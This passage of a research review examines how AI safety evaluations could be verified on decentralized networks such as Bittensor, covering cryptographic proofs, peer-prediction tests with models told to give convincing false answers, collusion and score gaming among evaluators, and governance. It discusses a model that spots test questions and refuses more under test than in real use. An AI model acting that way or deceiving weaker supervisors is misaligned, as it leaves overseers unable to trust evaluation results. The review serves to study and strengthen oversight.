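The last row leaves an easy way to cheat. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose it refuses each request 80% of the time. A validator that runs every request twice and reports a refusal whenever it gets one will report a refusal rate of about 96%, even though every reply is real and every proof is valid. To prevent this, the network has to fix the prompts and the random numbers before the run. Sable can then prove that the model used them, but FlashProve doesn't check random choices.

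Proving which AI judge graded the replies doesn't make the grades fair. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven AI models grade answers with and without being told which model wrote them, and concluded that the name sways judges on sensitive topics. Their evidence is thin, because only 3 of 36 comparisons in their two main categories reached the usual threshold of statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about two. But if a judge is biased, a proof will still verify its grades. A proof will also verify the results of a simple program that counts every reply containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal, even if the reply goes on to give instructions.

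### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even a proof that covers all 100 requests, the random numbers and the judge is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues concede.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking of any safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. The 97 refusals show how the model responds to requests like these, but not what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. Even for similar requests, the figure is rough. If the 100 requests were drawn at random from a larger set, the refusal rate for the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%.

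A proof can show that the model received, say, 10,000 attacks, so a validator can't report a clean result without running any. But the proof doesn't show whether the attacks were any good. A lazy validator could generate 10,000 rewordings of one weak attack, and if the prompts stayed secret, readers couldn't tell.

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders can't confirm that the system a lab tested is the one they are using. Proofs can help only if the developer keeps supplying them after release. Proving every reply would take a lot of computation, so South and colleagues suggest that users challenge some of them. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model in 1% of its replies, 300 random challenges have a 95% chance of exposing it. The hash of the parameters doesn't cover the whole product. A provider can keep the same parameters but change the hidden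 instructions it adds to each prompt, or cut the time the model spends reasoning. Song's design therefore includes the hidden instructions in the commitment.

A cryptographic proof can record what a model did under test, but it cannot show what the model would have done had it believed the requests were real. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, identifies 90 as test questions, and refuses all 90. It takes the other 10 for real requests and refuses 7. The proof would correctly report 97 refusals, yet the model would refuse only 70% of such requests in ordinary use. Evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use has to come from that use or from prompts that resemble it. If replies are signed, a user who receives a harmful answer can prove to a regulator that the tested model wrote it.

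### Proofs in place of votes

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* that many decentralized networks rely on scores from evaluators because cryptographic checks require too much computation for chatbots that have to answer at once. This reason is much weaker for safety testing, where an evaluation can wait 16 minutes for its proofs. It still applies to long tests, because FlashProve handles 1,024 text tokens at a time and Sable up to 16,384, while an AI agent that works for hours on a hacking task can produce far more. The agent's results also depend on outside programs that the proofs don't cover.

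For shorter tests of open models, a subnet could have software draw the prompts and random numbers, assign them to validators and accept only replies that come with proofs. A validator that copied another's score would have no proof for its own prompts. A briber could no longer get a false result accepted, but could still pay validators to withhold a true one. The subnet could counter this by letting anyone supply a missing reply and publishing no score until it had every reply.

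Some voting would remain. Checking a FlashProve proof takes longer than the 12 seconds between Bittensor's blocks, so participants would have to check it outside the chain and report whether it passed. Yuma Consensus would still set their pay, and holders of a majority of the stake could refuse to reward valid proofs. But anyone could download the proofs and see that the majority was wrong, which is impossible when the record contains only scores.

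People or AI judges would still have to decide which requests belong in the test and whether a borderline reply counts as a refusal. If a proven grading program can settle 90 of the 100 replies, the judges need to examine only the other 10, plus a few of the 90 to check the program. Peer prediction should work better on those 10, because they are likely to be more evenly divided between safe and unsafe than the full 100.

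## Experiments with AI and human evaluators that check one another

Even with cryptographic proofs, people or AI judges must still grade borderline replies, and the theory of how to pay them depends on assumptions about how they behave. Since October 2025, several research groups have tested payment and voting rules on AI models and, in one case, on people. Most used questions with known answers, so they could check what evaluators reported or earned against those answers.

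### Weak judges and stronger deceivers

A validator may have to evaluate a model more capable than any AI judge it can run, and such a model may give false answers that the judge accepts as true. Three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested peer prediction for this situation in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (January 2026).

In their method, two participants, both AI models, answer the same question. A third model, which can be much smaller, estimates the probability of the second participant's answer, once without seeing the first participant's answer and once after seeing it. The first participant's payment is

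$$\ln P(A_2\mid A_1)-\ln P(A_2)$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two answers. If the first answer raises the small model's estimate from 10% to 20%, the payment is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, the payment is −0.69. The participants then swap roles. The small model never has to decide which answer is right. It supplies the probabilities that Miller and colleagues' original rule required a designer to know in advance.

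The researchers collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, and instructed some participants to give false but convincing answers. For comparison, they had AI judges rate answers directly on a scale from 1 to 10. The judges' ratings were worse than random guesses at telling honest answers from false ones when the liars were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the small model. According to the researchers, a weak model has to rely on another participant's answer to make its estimate, so a false answer does more damage to the estimate and earns less. The answer makes little difference to a capable model's estimate because that model can often work out the question itself.

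The method was much less reliable on single questions. When an honest and a lying copy of the same model competed, the honest one earned more on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved, compared with 50% by chance. A network that used the payments to flag lies might catch 75% of false answers but also flag 25% of honest ones. If 5% of all answers were false, only about one flag in seven would then be correct. The researchers advise testing several small models on questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best, so the method still needs some ground truth.

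The payments also correlated only weakly with whether an answer was correct. The correlation was 0.19 at best and fell to −0.16 when a model with 7 billion parameters made the estimates. When a model of that size simply rated the answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.24. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the researchers also compared average payments with average accuracy across subjects. The correlation between these averages was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deciding whether a reply is harmful is probably more like answering the humanities questions than the mathematics questions.

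The researchers prove that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium if everyone holds the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. If beliefs differ, their second proof needs large and varied groups. For example, suppose a question has four possible answers, seeing one answer changes the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and participants' beliefs differ by no more than that factor. Their formula then requires about 1,500 participants and as many estimating models to guarantee with 95% confidence that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. A Bittensor subnet usually has only 256 participants.

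Both proofs consider one participant who lies while the others stay honest. In an appendix, the researchers also tested two and three liars among four copies of Llama 3.1. When a 7-billion-parameter model made the estimates, a lone liar earned less than the honest participants, but two or three liars earned more. With a 360-million-parameter model, the honest participants earned more than the liars when there were two, and results were mixed when there were three. The liars did not conspire; the researchers asked them to give convincing false answers, but did not ask them to agree on the same ones or to earn as much as possible.

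One experiment did let a model adapt to the payments. The researchers first trained a Llama model on 50,000 false answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the better-paid answer in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that calculated the payments had only 135 million parameters. But the researchers had collected the answers beforehand, so the training couldn't uncover ways of earning more that didn't already appear in them.

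### Paying small evaluators for agreement

Networks that run language models for customers have to score many answers quickly. Proof of Quality (PoQ) does this with small evaluator models, whose combined score determines what the answering model earns. Researchers at DGrid AI have tested it in a series of papers, beginning with *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025).

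The researchers had five small language models answer 200 questions about Wikipedia passages and summarize 200 news articles. Three evaluators scored each result by comparing it with a reference answer, and the researchers checked those scores against a simple measure of how much wording the result shared with the reference. In a simulation of 5,000 rounds, each evaluator earned more the closer its score was to the average of the three, with a deduction for slowness.

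| Evaluator | Correlation with reference scores | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| MiniLM | −0.24 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa | −0.04 | 0.54 |

MiniLM tended to give worse answers higher scores, yet it earned 97% as much as the best evaluator. DeBERTa lost pay for being slow. Tian and colleagues suggest that MiniLM's pay shows that the mechanism rewards diversity among evaluators, but the payment formula has no term for diversity or accuracy. An evaluator whose scores happen to stay near the average is paid well even if those scores are inaccurate.

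### Medians and trust scores under attack

In January 2026, Tian and colleagues compared several ways of combining scores from five evaluators. Without attackers, the average score had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference scores, and the median had a correlation of 0.75. The median kept one evaluator, whose scores had a correlation of −0.49, from distorting the result. It did about as well as the best single evaluator, and using it didn't require knowing which evaluator was best. Three of the five evaluators were similar models with correlations between 0.73 and 0.75, so this is good evidence for the median, the basis of Yuma Consensus, when most evaluators are reliable.

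The same evaluator could get very different results in the two papers. MiniLM's correlation was −0.24 in the December paper and 0.39 in the January one, while DeBERTa's went from −0.04 to −0.49. The papers rescaled and averaged the scores differently, which may explain part of the change. A network that relied on a single test of an evaluator could badly misjudge it.

Tian and colleagues then replaced some evaluators' scores with false ones. They tried four scripts: adding random errors, making large errors now and then, lowering every score and raising every score. They also tested trust weights, which give evaluators less influence if they often disagree with the consensus. With four of the five evaluators malicious, the average pay of the answering models changed as follows:

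| Attack | Average | Median | Trust-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large errors | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering scores | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising scores | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The simulation drew three evaluators for each answer, so attackers were always in the majority. Under the two kinds of error, the median changed pay less than the average did. When the attackers all lowered or all raised their scores, the median did worse, because the average still included any honest score. Tian and colleagues also tested a trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest scores, but with three evaluators this leaves only the median. A smaller share of attackers would still hold a majority on some panels. If two of the five evaluators were malicious, a random panel of three would include both 30% of the time.

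The small changes in the first two rows are changes in average pay, so they don't show that individual scores are reliable. Random errors can make individual scores useless and still cancel out across 5,000 rounds.

The trust weights made almost no difference. The software raised an evaluator's trust whenever its score was within five points of the consensus on a ten-point scale, so an evaluator that was regularly off by four points would still have gained trust. Tian and colleagues found that many weights could rise to the maximum, where they no longer separated good evaluators from bad ones. The attackers also helped set the consensus that the software used to judge them. Tian and colleagues recommend adding occasional tasks with better supervision, which would work much like planted tests.

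All of these evaluators saw a reference answer, which a live network usually doesn't have. In *PoQ-Judge*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore trained judges to work without one. On 300 new examples, the best judge reached a correlation of 0.75 with the reference scores, better than any evaluator that could see the reference. It did well on questions (0.83) but poorly on summaries (0.20). The researchers attribute the weak summary result mainly to their reference scores, since a good summary can use different words from the reference. This is plausible, but it means the experiment can't show how well the judge grades longer texts. The judges also learned from GPT-4o-mini's scores, so a network that relied on these judges could share that model's mistakes.

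In the same paper, agreement among evaluators correlated negatively with quality (−0.21). The researchers tried to improve the scoring formula during the simulation by adjusting each signal's weight. One method checked 5% of rounds against reference answers and learned to give agreement little weight. None of the methods raised average pay, because pay depended on closeness to the consensus, and more accurate scores could be further from it. A network that measured success by pay would therefore have rejected the lower weight on agreement.

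### Consistent scores that are wrong

*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* describes CoEvalChain, formerly InfiCoEvalChain, a design for sharing the work of running benchmarks. Participants stake tokens, test a model on their own machines and submit sealed scores. For each score $s_i$, the software calculates a weight

$$w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{(s_i-M)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $M$ is the median and $\sigma$ is 1 to 1.5 times the typical distance from it. Participants then divide 100 tokens in proportion to their weights. A participant whose score is $2\sigma$ from the median earns about 14% as much as one who matches it, even if that participant ran the test correctly and the others didn't.

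The researchers evaluated five models on five benchmarks, both centrally and with the work divided among different machines and settings. Dividing the work made the results vary less in 22 of 25 cases. On a coding benchmark, Qwen3-14B averaged 54.7% in the central tests and 43.5% when the work was divided. The central results varied by 3.3 points and the divided ones by 0.5. The smaller variation doesn't make the divided results more accurate, so it is unclear which average is closer to the model's true ability.

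In a simulation of collusion, the researchers took 100 reports of one model's score on a knowledge test and replaced some with an identical, inflated score. Ten false reports raised the result from 71.9% to 72.7%, enough to overtake a rival model at 72.5%. With 50 false reports, the software's outlier filter kept all 50 and threw out 40 of the 50 honest ones. The filter measures how far reports typically lie from the median, and many identical reports make that distance very small. The published margin of error also shrank as the result became less accurate.

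Commit-reveal doesn't prevent collusion, because colluders can agree on a score before submitting it. PolyLink, another decentralized platform for language models, slashes participants' stake based on the median score. Under such a rule, an honest participant who disagreed with a false median could lose stake as well as pay.

### Human auditors and slashing

The October 2025 version of *TRUST* adds people to the pool of evaluators. It describes a system that audits reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some AI models write before they answer. An AI model splits each trace into small parts, from the overall goal down to single calculations. Depending on a part's type and difficulty, computer programs, AI models or people check it and cast sealed votes.

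In the researchers' example, a human auditor earns 6 tokens for a correct vote and risks losing 8 for a wrong one, with the chance of loss rising to 50% for auditors with the worst record. An honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time earns at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 tokens per vote on average, while one who always votes wrongly and has the worst record loses an average of 4. The calculation assumes that the correct answer is known. If the system instead treats the majority's answer as correct, it penalizes an honest minority.

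Auditors can earn more by approving every step than by working honestly. The researchers estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct. At 80%, an auditor who approves everything earns at least 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4 tokens per vote. That is a third more than an honest auditor earns, and it takes no work. This auditor also gets a better reputation, because reputation depends on the share of correct votes. The researchers propose planting steps with known errors. If honest auditors judge 70% of those correctly, as they do other steps, more than one step in eight would have to be a planted error before honest work paid better.

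The researchers tested the voting system on 200 reasoning traces whose errors they knew. The system was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among AI models and 67.7% for the best single model. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes at random, the system's accuracy fell to 63.4%, compared with 61.4% for the majority vote. Its lead over the majority vote therefore shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0, although the researchers write that it grows as more votes are false. With 20% of the votes flipped, the system's accuracy also varied by 3.8 points, which is more than its lead.

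In the experiment with human evaluators, fifteen computer science PhD students checked solutions to ten school-level math problems. When they worked within TRUST alongside programs and AI models, the F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people working alone and 0.30 to 0.50 for single AI models. TRUST's score dropped to 0.40 when the software divided the traces by length instead of by logical structure. The result therefore depended heavily on the AI model that divided up the work, and an open network would need to check that model too. Ten problems are too few to show whether the advantage would hold for other tasks.

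### Hiding the model's name from AI judges

AI judges may favor answers from certain models. In a 200-question test in the TRUST paper, GPT-OSS-20B approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than another model's. TRUST hides which model wrote each part, and the paper reports no such bias for it. But TRUST was right only 34.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B.

In August 2026, Pardasani and Singh had seven AI judges score three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the name of each answer's author. Half the questions were factual and half were about politics or preferences. Three of the 36 main comparisons were statistically significant, but none would remain so after a standard correction for the number of comparisons. The correction lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0014, and the smallest p-value was 0.0042.

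The most striking results come from smaller groups of questions. One judge, GLM 5.1, scored answers by Sarvam M, an Indian model, 7 points higher on the contest over computer chips when the answers were labeled with the model's name (p = 0.025). Another, Llama 3.3, raised its scores for GPT-OSS by 1.56 points on nine political questions (p = 0.003). Looking at many small groups makes such findings likely by chance, and Pardasani and Singh describe the study as a pilot. They also define the effect inconsistently. Their formula subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive result would mean a drop, but their text treats it as a rise.

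Pardasani and Singh built a prototype that uses commit-reveal to prove that judges didn't know who wrote an answer. An AI judge scores an anonymous answer and posts a hash of the score to a test blockchain. The model that wrote the answer then reveals its identity, and the judge reveals the score. This fixes the score before the model's identity becomes public.

The hash shows when the judge committed to a score, but not whether it knew which model it was scoring. Someone could have privately told the judge's operator the model's name, or the judge could have recognized the model's style, as Pardasani and Singh acknowledge. An operator could also run the judge ten times and commit the score it liked best. Secure hardware could prevent this if it accepted each answer only once. A validator that has to question the model directly will usually know which model it is, so for many safety tests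 someone else would have to collect the replies and remove the model's name.

### Secret tests from many contributors

Evaluators who agree on accurate grades can still produce a misleading result if the test is poor. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system in which a community writes and runs the tests. The paper argues for the design and presents a prototype.

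PeerBench keeps questions secret until a model takes the test in a sealed environment. Before publishing anything, validators post hashes of their questions and answers. They later reveal a random selection so that other validators can check the quality of those questions and look for leaks. Each round, PeerBench replaces some questions and releases the old ones for research. Validators build a reputation and can lose stake for misconduct. The random checks usefully add to the planted tests discussed earlier because they let others review the people who write the questions.

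Wohnig and colleagues also point out that selecting questions by which models fail them can distort a comparison. Suppose models A and B each resist half of all attacks. If a subnet pays miners to break A, A will fail every attack they submit, while B may still resist half. A test made from these attacks would make B look much safer than A, although the two are equally safe. Each reported failure would still be real, and anyone could reproduce it. To compare models fairly, the subnet would have to choose the attacks before trying them on any model.

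### Comparing the studies

| Study | What the researchers measured | Attackers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* | Honesty and accuracy | Models told or trained to mislead | Exam questions in 85 subjects |
| Tian and colleagues, three papers | Similarity to reference answers, and pay | Scripted false scores | Reading comprehension and news summaries |
| *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* | Mostly how much scores varied | Identical inflated reports | Knowledge, science, math and coding tests |
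| *TRUST* | Accuracy | Randomly flipped votes | Academic questions and school math |
| Pardasani and Singh | Change in score when judges learn the author | None | Factual, political and preference questions |

Most of the attackers followed a script, which probably makes the defenses look more effective than they would be against people who profit from cheating. Suppose five auditors check each of 20 reasoning steps, and an attacker controls 20 of the 100 votes. If the attacker casts one false vote on each step, the results don't change. But an attacker who can choose where to vote could cast three false votes on each of six steps and decide all six. Random flips, like those in the TRUST experiment, are closer to casting one false vote per step.

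None of the experiments in the table asked evaluators to decide whether an AI system's reply was dangerous. The closest task was detecting models that lie on exam questions, but those questions have correct answers. Errors were also common in most of the tests, whereas a well-protected model may fail only rarely, and a validator that approves everything does best when failures are rare.

A more informative experiment would pay participants real money, let them change their software and talk to each other between rounds, and offer some of them a bonus for getting a false verdict accepted. A realistically small share of the replies would be ones experts already knew to be harmful, and the main result would be how many of those the group missed. If 100 of 2,000 replies were harmful, researchers could measure a detection rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points.

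## Measurements of Bittensor: who controls the scores

The attackers in those experiments mostly followed scripts, but Bittensor's ledger, which anyone can download, shows what participants do when they can earn real money. Lui and Sun analyzed 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets, the accounts that hold tokens. The records cover all 64 subnets active at the time and run from March 2023 to February 2025.

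### How few wallets hold a majority

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, which is enough to set the scores under Yuma Consensus.

These percentages are hard to convert into numbers of wallets. Lui and Sun count 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in the largest subnets, but a subnet normally has room for only 256 participants at a time, so their totals must include many that had already left. One percent could therefore mean 100 wallets out of 10,000 or two or three out of 256. In their daily snapshots, which are easier to interpret, a majority typically took 1% to 2% of the wallets, or about three to five in a full subnet.

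Lui and Sun also report two standard measures of concentration. The Gini coefficient is half the average gap between two wallets' holdings, divided by the average holding:

$$G=\frac{1}{2n^2\bar x}\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|$$

The Gini coefficient of stake is 0 if all wallets hold the same amount and close to 1 if one of many wallets holds everything. The median subnet had a Gini of 0.99, partly because so many wallets hold almost nothing, and miners don't need stake to earn. If 20 validators had equal stakes and 236 miners had none, the Gini would be 0.92, even though each validator would have only 5% of the votes.

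The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, $H=\sum_i s_i^2$, so empty wallets don't affect it. Its median among validators was 0.06, the same as for about 17 validators with equal stakes. Nine of 17 equal validators can set a subnet's single consensus. US antitrust authorities would call a market with an index of 0.06 unconcentrated, but customers in a market can each choose a different firm. In the most concentrated subnet, the index was 0.47, close to the figure for two equal validators. Small and new subnets, which would include most that have just begun to offer evaluations, tended to be more concentrated.

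One person can own several wallets, so control may be even more concentrated than the figures suggest. Ownership is more widely spread than they suggest, because a validator's wallet also includes its delegators' tokens, but the validator alone decides how to score.

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, and may have an interest in making Bittensor look bad. Anyone can still recalculate their concentration figures from the public data, but their conclusions about pay are less certain.

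### Pay follows stake, but does it follow quality?

Lui and Sun calculated the correlations between stake, pay and performance within each subnet. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall in step, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and pay | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |
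| Performance and pay | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that pay depends mainly on stake and only weakly on quality. Validators' pay is linked to stake because the formula pays them in proportion to stake multiplied by validator trust. The formula for miners doesn't include their own stake, but Lui and Sun suggest that miners' stakes drive their earnings. It seems more likely that miners' earnings increase their stakes, since participants often stake the tokens they earn, as Maymin points out.

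The bigger problem is that Lui and Sun measure performance by agreement among validators. They use validator trust for validators and a related score called trust for miners. A miner that all validators rate as mediocre can have higher trust than one that some consider excellent and others poor. The low correlations therefore don't show whether good miners are well paid, and higher ones wouldn't have either.

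Paying validators more for high validator trust would probably make weight copying more profitable, because a copier that submits the consensus has the highest validator trust. Lui and Sun suggest this change because they expect it to discourage copying.

The chain contains no other data that could have provided a better measure. It records that a validator gave a miner a score of 0.6, but not the prompts, the replies or any tests. A subnet whose validators test every miner could leave the same records as one whose validators all run the same careless script. To check the scores, a researcher would have to repeat the tests with the original prompts and the same versions of the models.

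### A cap on large stakes

Lui and Sun propose making takeovers harder by capping how much of each wallet's stake counts. The cap would be the 88th percentile of stakes, the amount that 88% of wallets don't exceed. When they applied it to past data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1% or 2% to about 20%, or roughly 50 wallets in a full subnet.

The calculation assumes that large holders would leave their tokens where they are. If the cap were 1,000 tokens, someone with 10,000 in one wallet would have 1,000 votes, but could regain all 10,000 votes by splitting the tokens among ten wallets. Stake-weighting is meant to make fake identities useless for gaining votes, and a cap would make them useful again. The holder would still have to pay for a place in the subnet for each wallet, but a cap alone wouldn't put 50 people in control.

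### What moves subnet prices

Lui and Sun's data end on February 12, 2025, the day before Bittensor gave each subnet its own token and began to fund subnets according to the market. Until then, the 64 validators with the most staked TAO had decided how much each subnet received. FalconX notes that a far smaller group was effectively in charge, because votes were weighted by stake. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration and called for new measurements. Maymin's study covers the next 13 months, but it records how many tokens people staked in each subnet, not how votes were distributed among validators.

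It does help explain the token prices that now influence funding. Over those 13 months, the tokens of the smallest third of subnets rose by an average of 0.87% a day against TAO, while those of the largest third fell by 0.14%. Maymin traces most of this gap to the way the trading pools work. If someone stakes $\Delta\tau$ TAO in a pool that holds $\tau$, the price changes by about

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p}\approx\frac{2\,\Delta\tau}{\tau}.$$

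Adding five TAO raises the price by about 2% in a pool of 500 TAO and by 0.02% in a pool of 50,000, so small subnets gain the most when participants put newly issued tokens back into their subnets. After issuance halved in December 2025, the gap between small and large subnets shrank from 1.17 to 0.51 percentage points a day, close to the predicted half. The drop is statistically significant in the 45 and 60 days on either side of the halving, but not over the full period. The network had also changed its funding rule a month before the halving.

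Prices also had momentum. Tokens that had risen most over the previous 30 days then outperformed those that had risen least by 0.68 percentage points a day.

Neither pattern concerns how well a subnet does its work. Maymin's data don't measure quality, so the study can't show whether traders reward good work. Traders also have little reason to investigate. The median small subnet had about 540 TAO in its pool, worth $186,000 at the time, so anyone who discovered that its work was excellent could invest only a modest sum before driving up the price. *No More Free Lunch on Failed Subnets*, an article on the community news site The TAO Daily, explains that until a recent fix, investors could even profit from holding a dying subnet's token because the network itself kept buying it.

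A price also doesn't guarantee that a subnet will last. During the 13 months Maymin studied, new projects replaced old ones in 21 of the 128 places and took over their numbers. The July 2026 rule change then concentrated funding further. Bittensor's *v440 upgrade* reports that the inverse of the Herfindahl index, which gives the equivalent number of equally funded subnets, fell from about 50 to about 22.

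### Gaming and collective punishment

Some of the clearest accusations of gaming come from Bittensor's own leadership. In May 2026, its co-founder Jacob Steeves announced that the network would cut off new TAO to several kinds of subnet, which The TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* lists. One kind had no code, and its operators used their stake to direct miners' pay to themselves. The scores on such a subnet can agree perfectly without anyone doing any work. Steeves also accused subnet 104 of exploiting the rule that tied funding to the amount of TAO people staked. *Bittensor Cleans House* describes the policy as a way to stop subnets that contribute little from taking up places and diluting the funding of active ones. Both articles rely on Steeves's account and don't include the subnet owners' side.

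Operators describe cheating by miners mostly in general terms. *Dealing with Subnet Exploits*, a policy from the validator company Crucible Labs, calls claims and evidence of exploitation "inevitable". The company asks subnet owners to stop new registrations until they have fixed the fault, and says it will withdraw support from those who dismiss solid evidence. ORO, a subnet operator, explains in *how we stop miners from abusing our incentive mechanism* that every competitor knows a test problem as soon as validators use it. Since validators can also collude with miners, ORO concludes that "there's no durable secret". Planted tests would be hard to keep secret for the same reasons.

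Validators can also punish a subnet they think is cheating by giving all their weight to a key that belongs to the subnet's owner, which makes the chain withhold the miners' pay. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)* (2026) says that validators have enforced norms this way throughout the network's history. If enough stake takes part, the remaining validators "will have to follow suit" or lose income. Bittensor presents this as an advantage because not every validator needs to care about policing.

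This pressure may help against fraud, but it also means that an on-chain score is sometimes a penalty rather than a judgment of anyone's work. A validator that found the miners excellent would lose money by reporting it. In the many subnets that FalconX found withholding nearly all miners' pay in April 2026, the scores contained almost no information about miners.

Bittensor's defense is that validators and their delegators own tokens, so they want the network to do well, and that delegators can move their stake away from validators who behave badly. In August 2025, the staking platform TrustedStake pledged never to delegate to weight copiers, and claimed that copiers no longer earned noticeably more than other validators (The TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*). It gave no figures, and it identifies copiers from the chain's data, where they can look like honest validators.

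### Who can halt or change the chain

A majority of the stake can decide a subnet's scores, but it can't change the rules that turn scores into pay. That power belongs to the Triumvirate, three developers appointed by the Opentensor Foundation. Any two of them can change the chain's software, including Yuma Consensus. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) states that there is no on-chain voting and the network has removed an earlier senate of large stakeholders.

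The foundation used its control of the network in July 2024, when thieves took about $8 million in TAO by uploading a fake version of Bittensor's software that stole users' keys. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the thefts began at 7:06 p.m. UTC on July 2. By 7:41 the foundation had cut off access to the chain and stopped all transactions, and the chain was still halted about a day and a half later. The halt probably saved some users' money, but it also showed that one organization could stop every subnet at once.

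A public dispute followed in April 2026, when Covenant AI, one of Bittensor's best-known developers, left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre" and said Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending funding to Covenant's subnets and selling tokens to pressure the company, The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

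Steeves replied the next day: "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions." He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because they weren't running, and that the sales had reduced their funding just as anyone's would. He said the sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) adds that he didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. Outsiders can check the sales on the chain, but they can't check how much influence Steeves has over the people who hold the keys.

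Less than seven weeks later, the network did begin to suspend funding. Steeves, posting on GitHub as unconst (2026), submitted a change that let only the holders of the master key turn a subnet's funding on or off. According to Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled*, funding is off for new subnets until those holders turn it on. A subnet without funding can keep scoring miners and paying them in its own token, but no new TAO enters the pool that supports the token's price.

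Steeves's criteria for using the switch concern inactivity and abuse, not a subnet's findings. But the decisions are made case by case, so the operators of a safety-testing subnet that embarrassed someone powerful would have to trust the people making them. Travis Millott, a commentator who finds the criteria reasonable, warns in The TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters* that the switch centralizes power, and asks whether it will be temporary.

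Under a rule that Steeves planned to launch in May 2026, people who lock up enough of a subnet's tokens could also take it over from its owner. The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* gives a threshold of 10% for subnets more than a year old. Since the owner writes the scoring rules, a developer whose model was being tested might find a takeover cheaper than buying a majority of the votes.

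Bittensor says in its roadmap that centralized control of the chain by two of three key holders was "beneficial in bootstrapping" the network but has to end. Steeves has stepped down as chief executive of the foundation and calls the foundation's control of the chain a vulnerability as governments and large institutions take notice (The TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*).

A June draft of Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) gave June 24 as the date the replacement went live, but in August Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) described it as not yet in use. Under the plan, about 20 approved people could propose changes. If two of the three Triumvirate members agreed to a change, up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners would have one or two days to object. The change would take effect unless at least 51% of them voted against it, even if most of them didn't vote.

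## Reports on networks that already offer safety testing

Several Bittensor subnets pay people to find failures in AI systems or to build tools that find them. Most public information about these subnets comes from the projects themselves or from The TAO Daily, whose coverage is largely promotional. No AI lab or regulator is known to rely on their scores.

### Trishool's test scenarios

Trishool, on subnet 23, builds on Petri, an open-source tool for testing how AI models behave. *A Multi Agent Extension for Petri* explains that Petri uses three AI models: an auditor that turns a short description, called a seed, into a simulated situation, the model being tested in that situation, and a judge that scores the tested model's behavior. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, and the company Meridian Labs now maintains it. Anthropic (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute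 has used Petri in its research, which is not evidence that the institute uses Trishool.

In Trishool's first phase, miners wrote seeds meant to expose behavior such as deception or power-seeking. Under the procedure Trishool publishes with its code, each miner can send at most one seed a day to a central platform, where AI models check whether it is too similar to an earlier one or contains a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Validators download the accepted seeds, run Petri in an isolated environment and return the output.

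Each seed is used to test five models, one of which is misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers shouldn't want. The seed scores 1 if the test picks out the misaligned model and 0 otherwise. This is a planted test with a whole model as the planted item, so the score has a ground truth. But a useless seed would succeed by luck in one run out of five. Requiring success in three independent runs would cut that chance to less than 1%. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one a developer created by accident.

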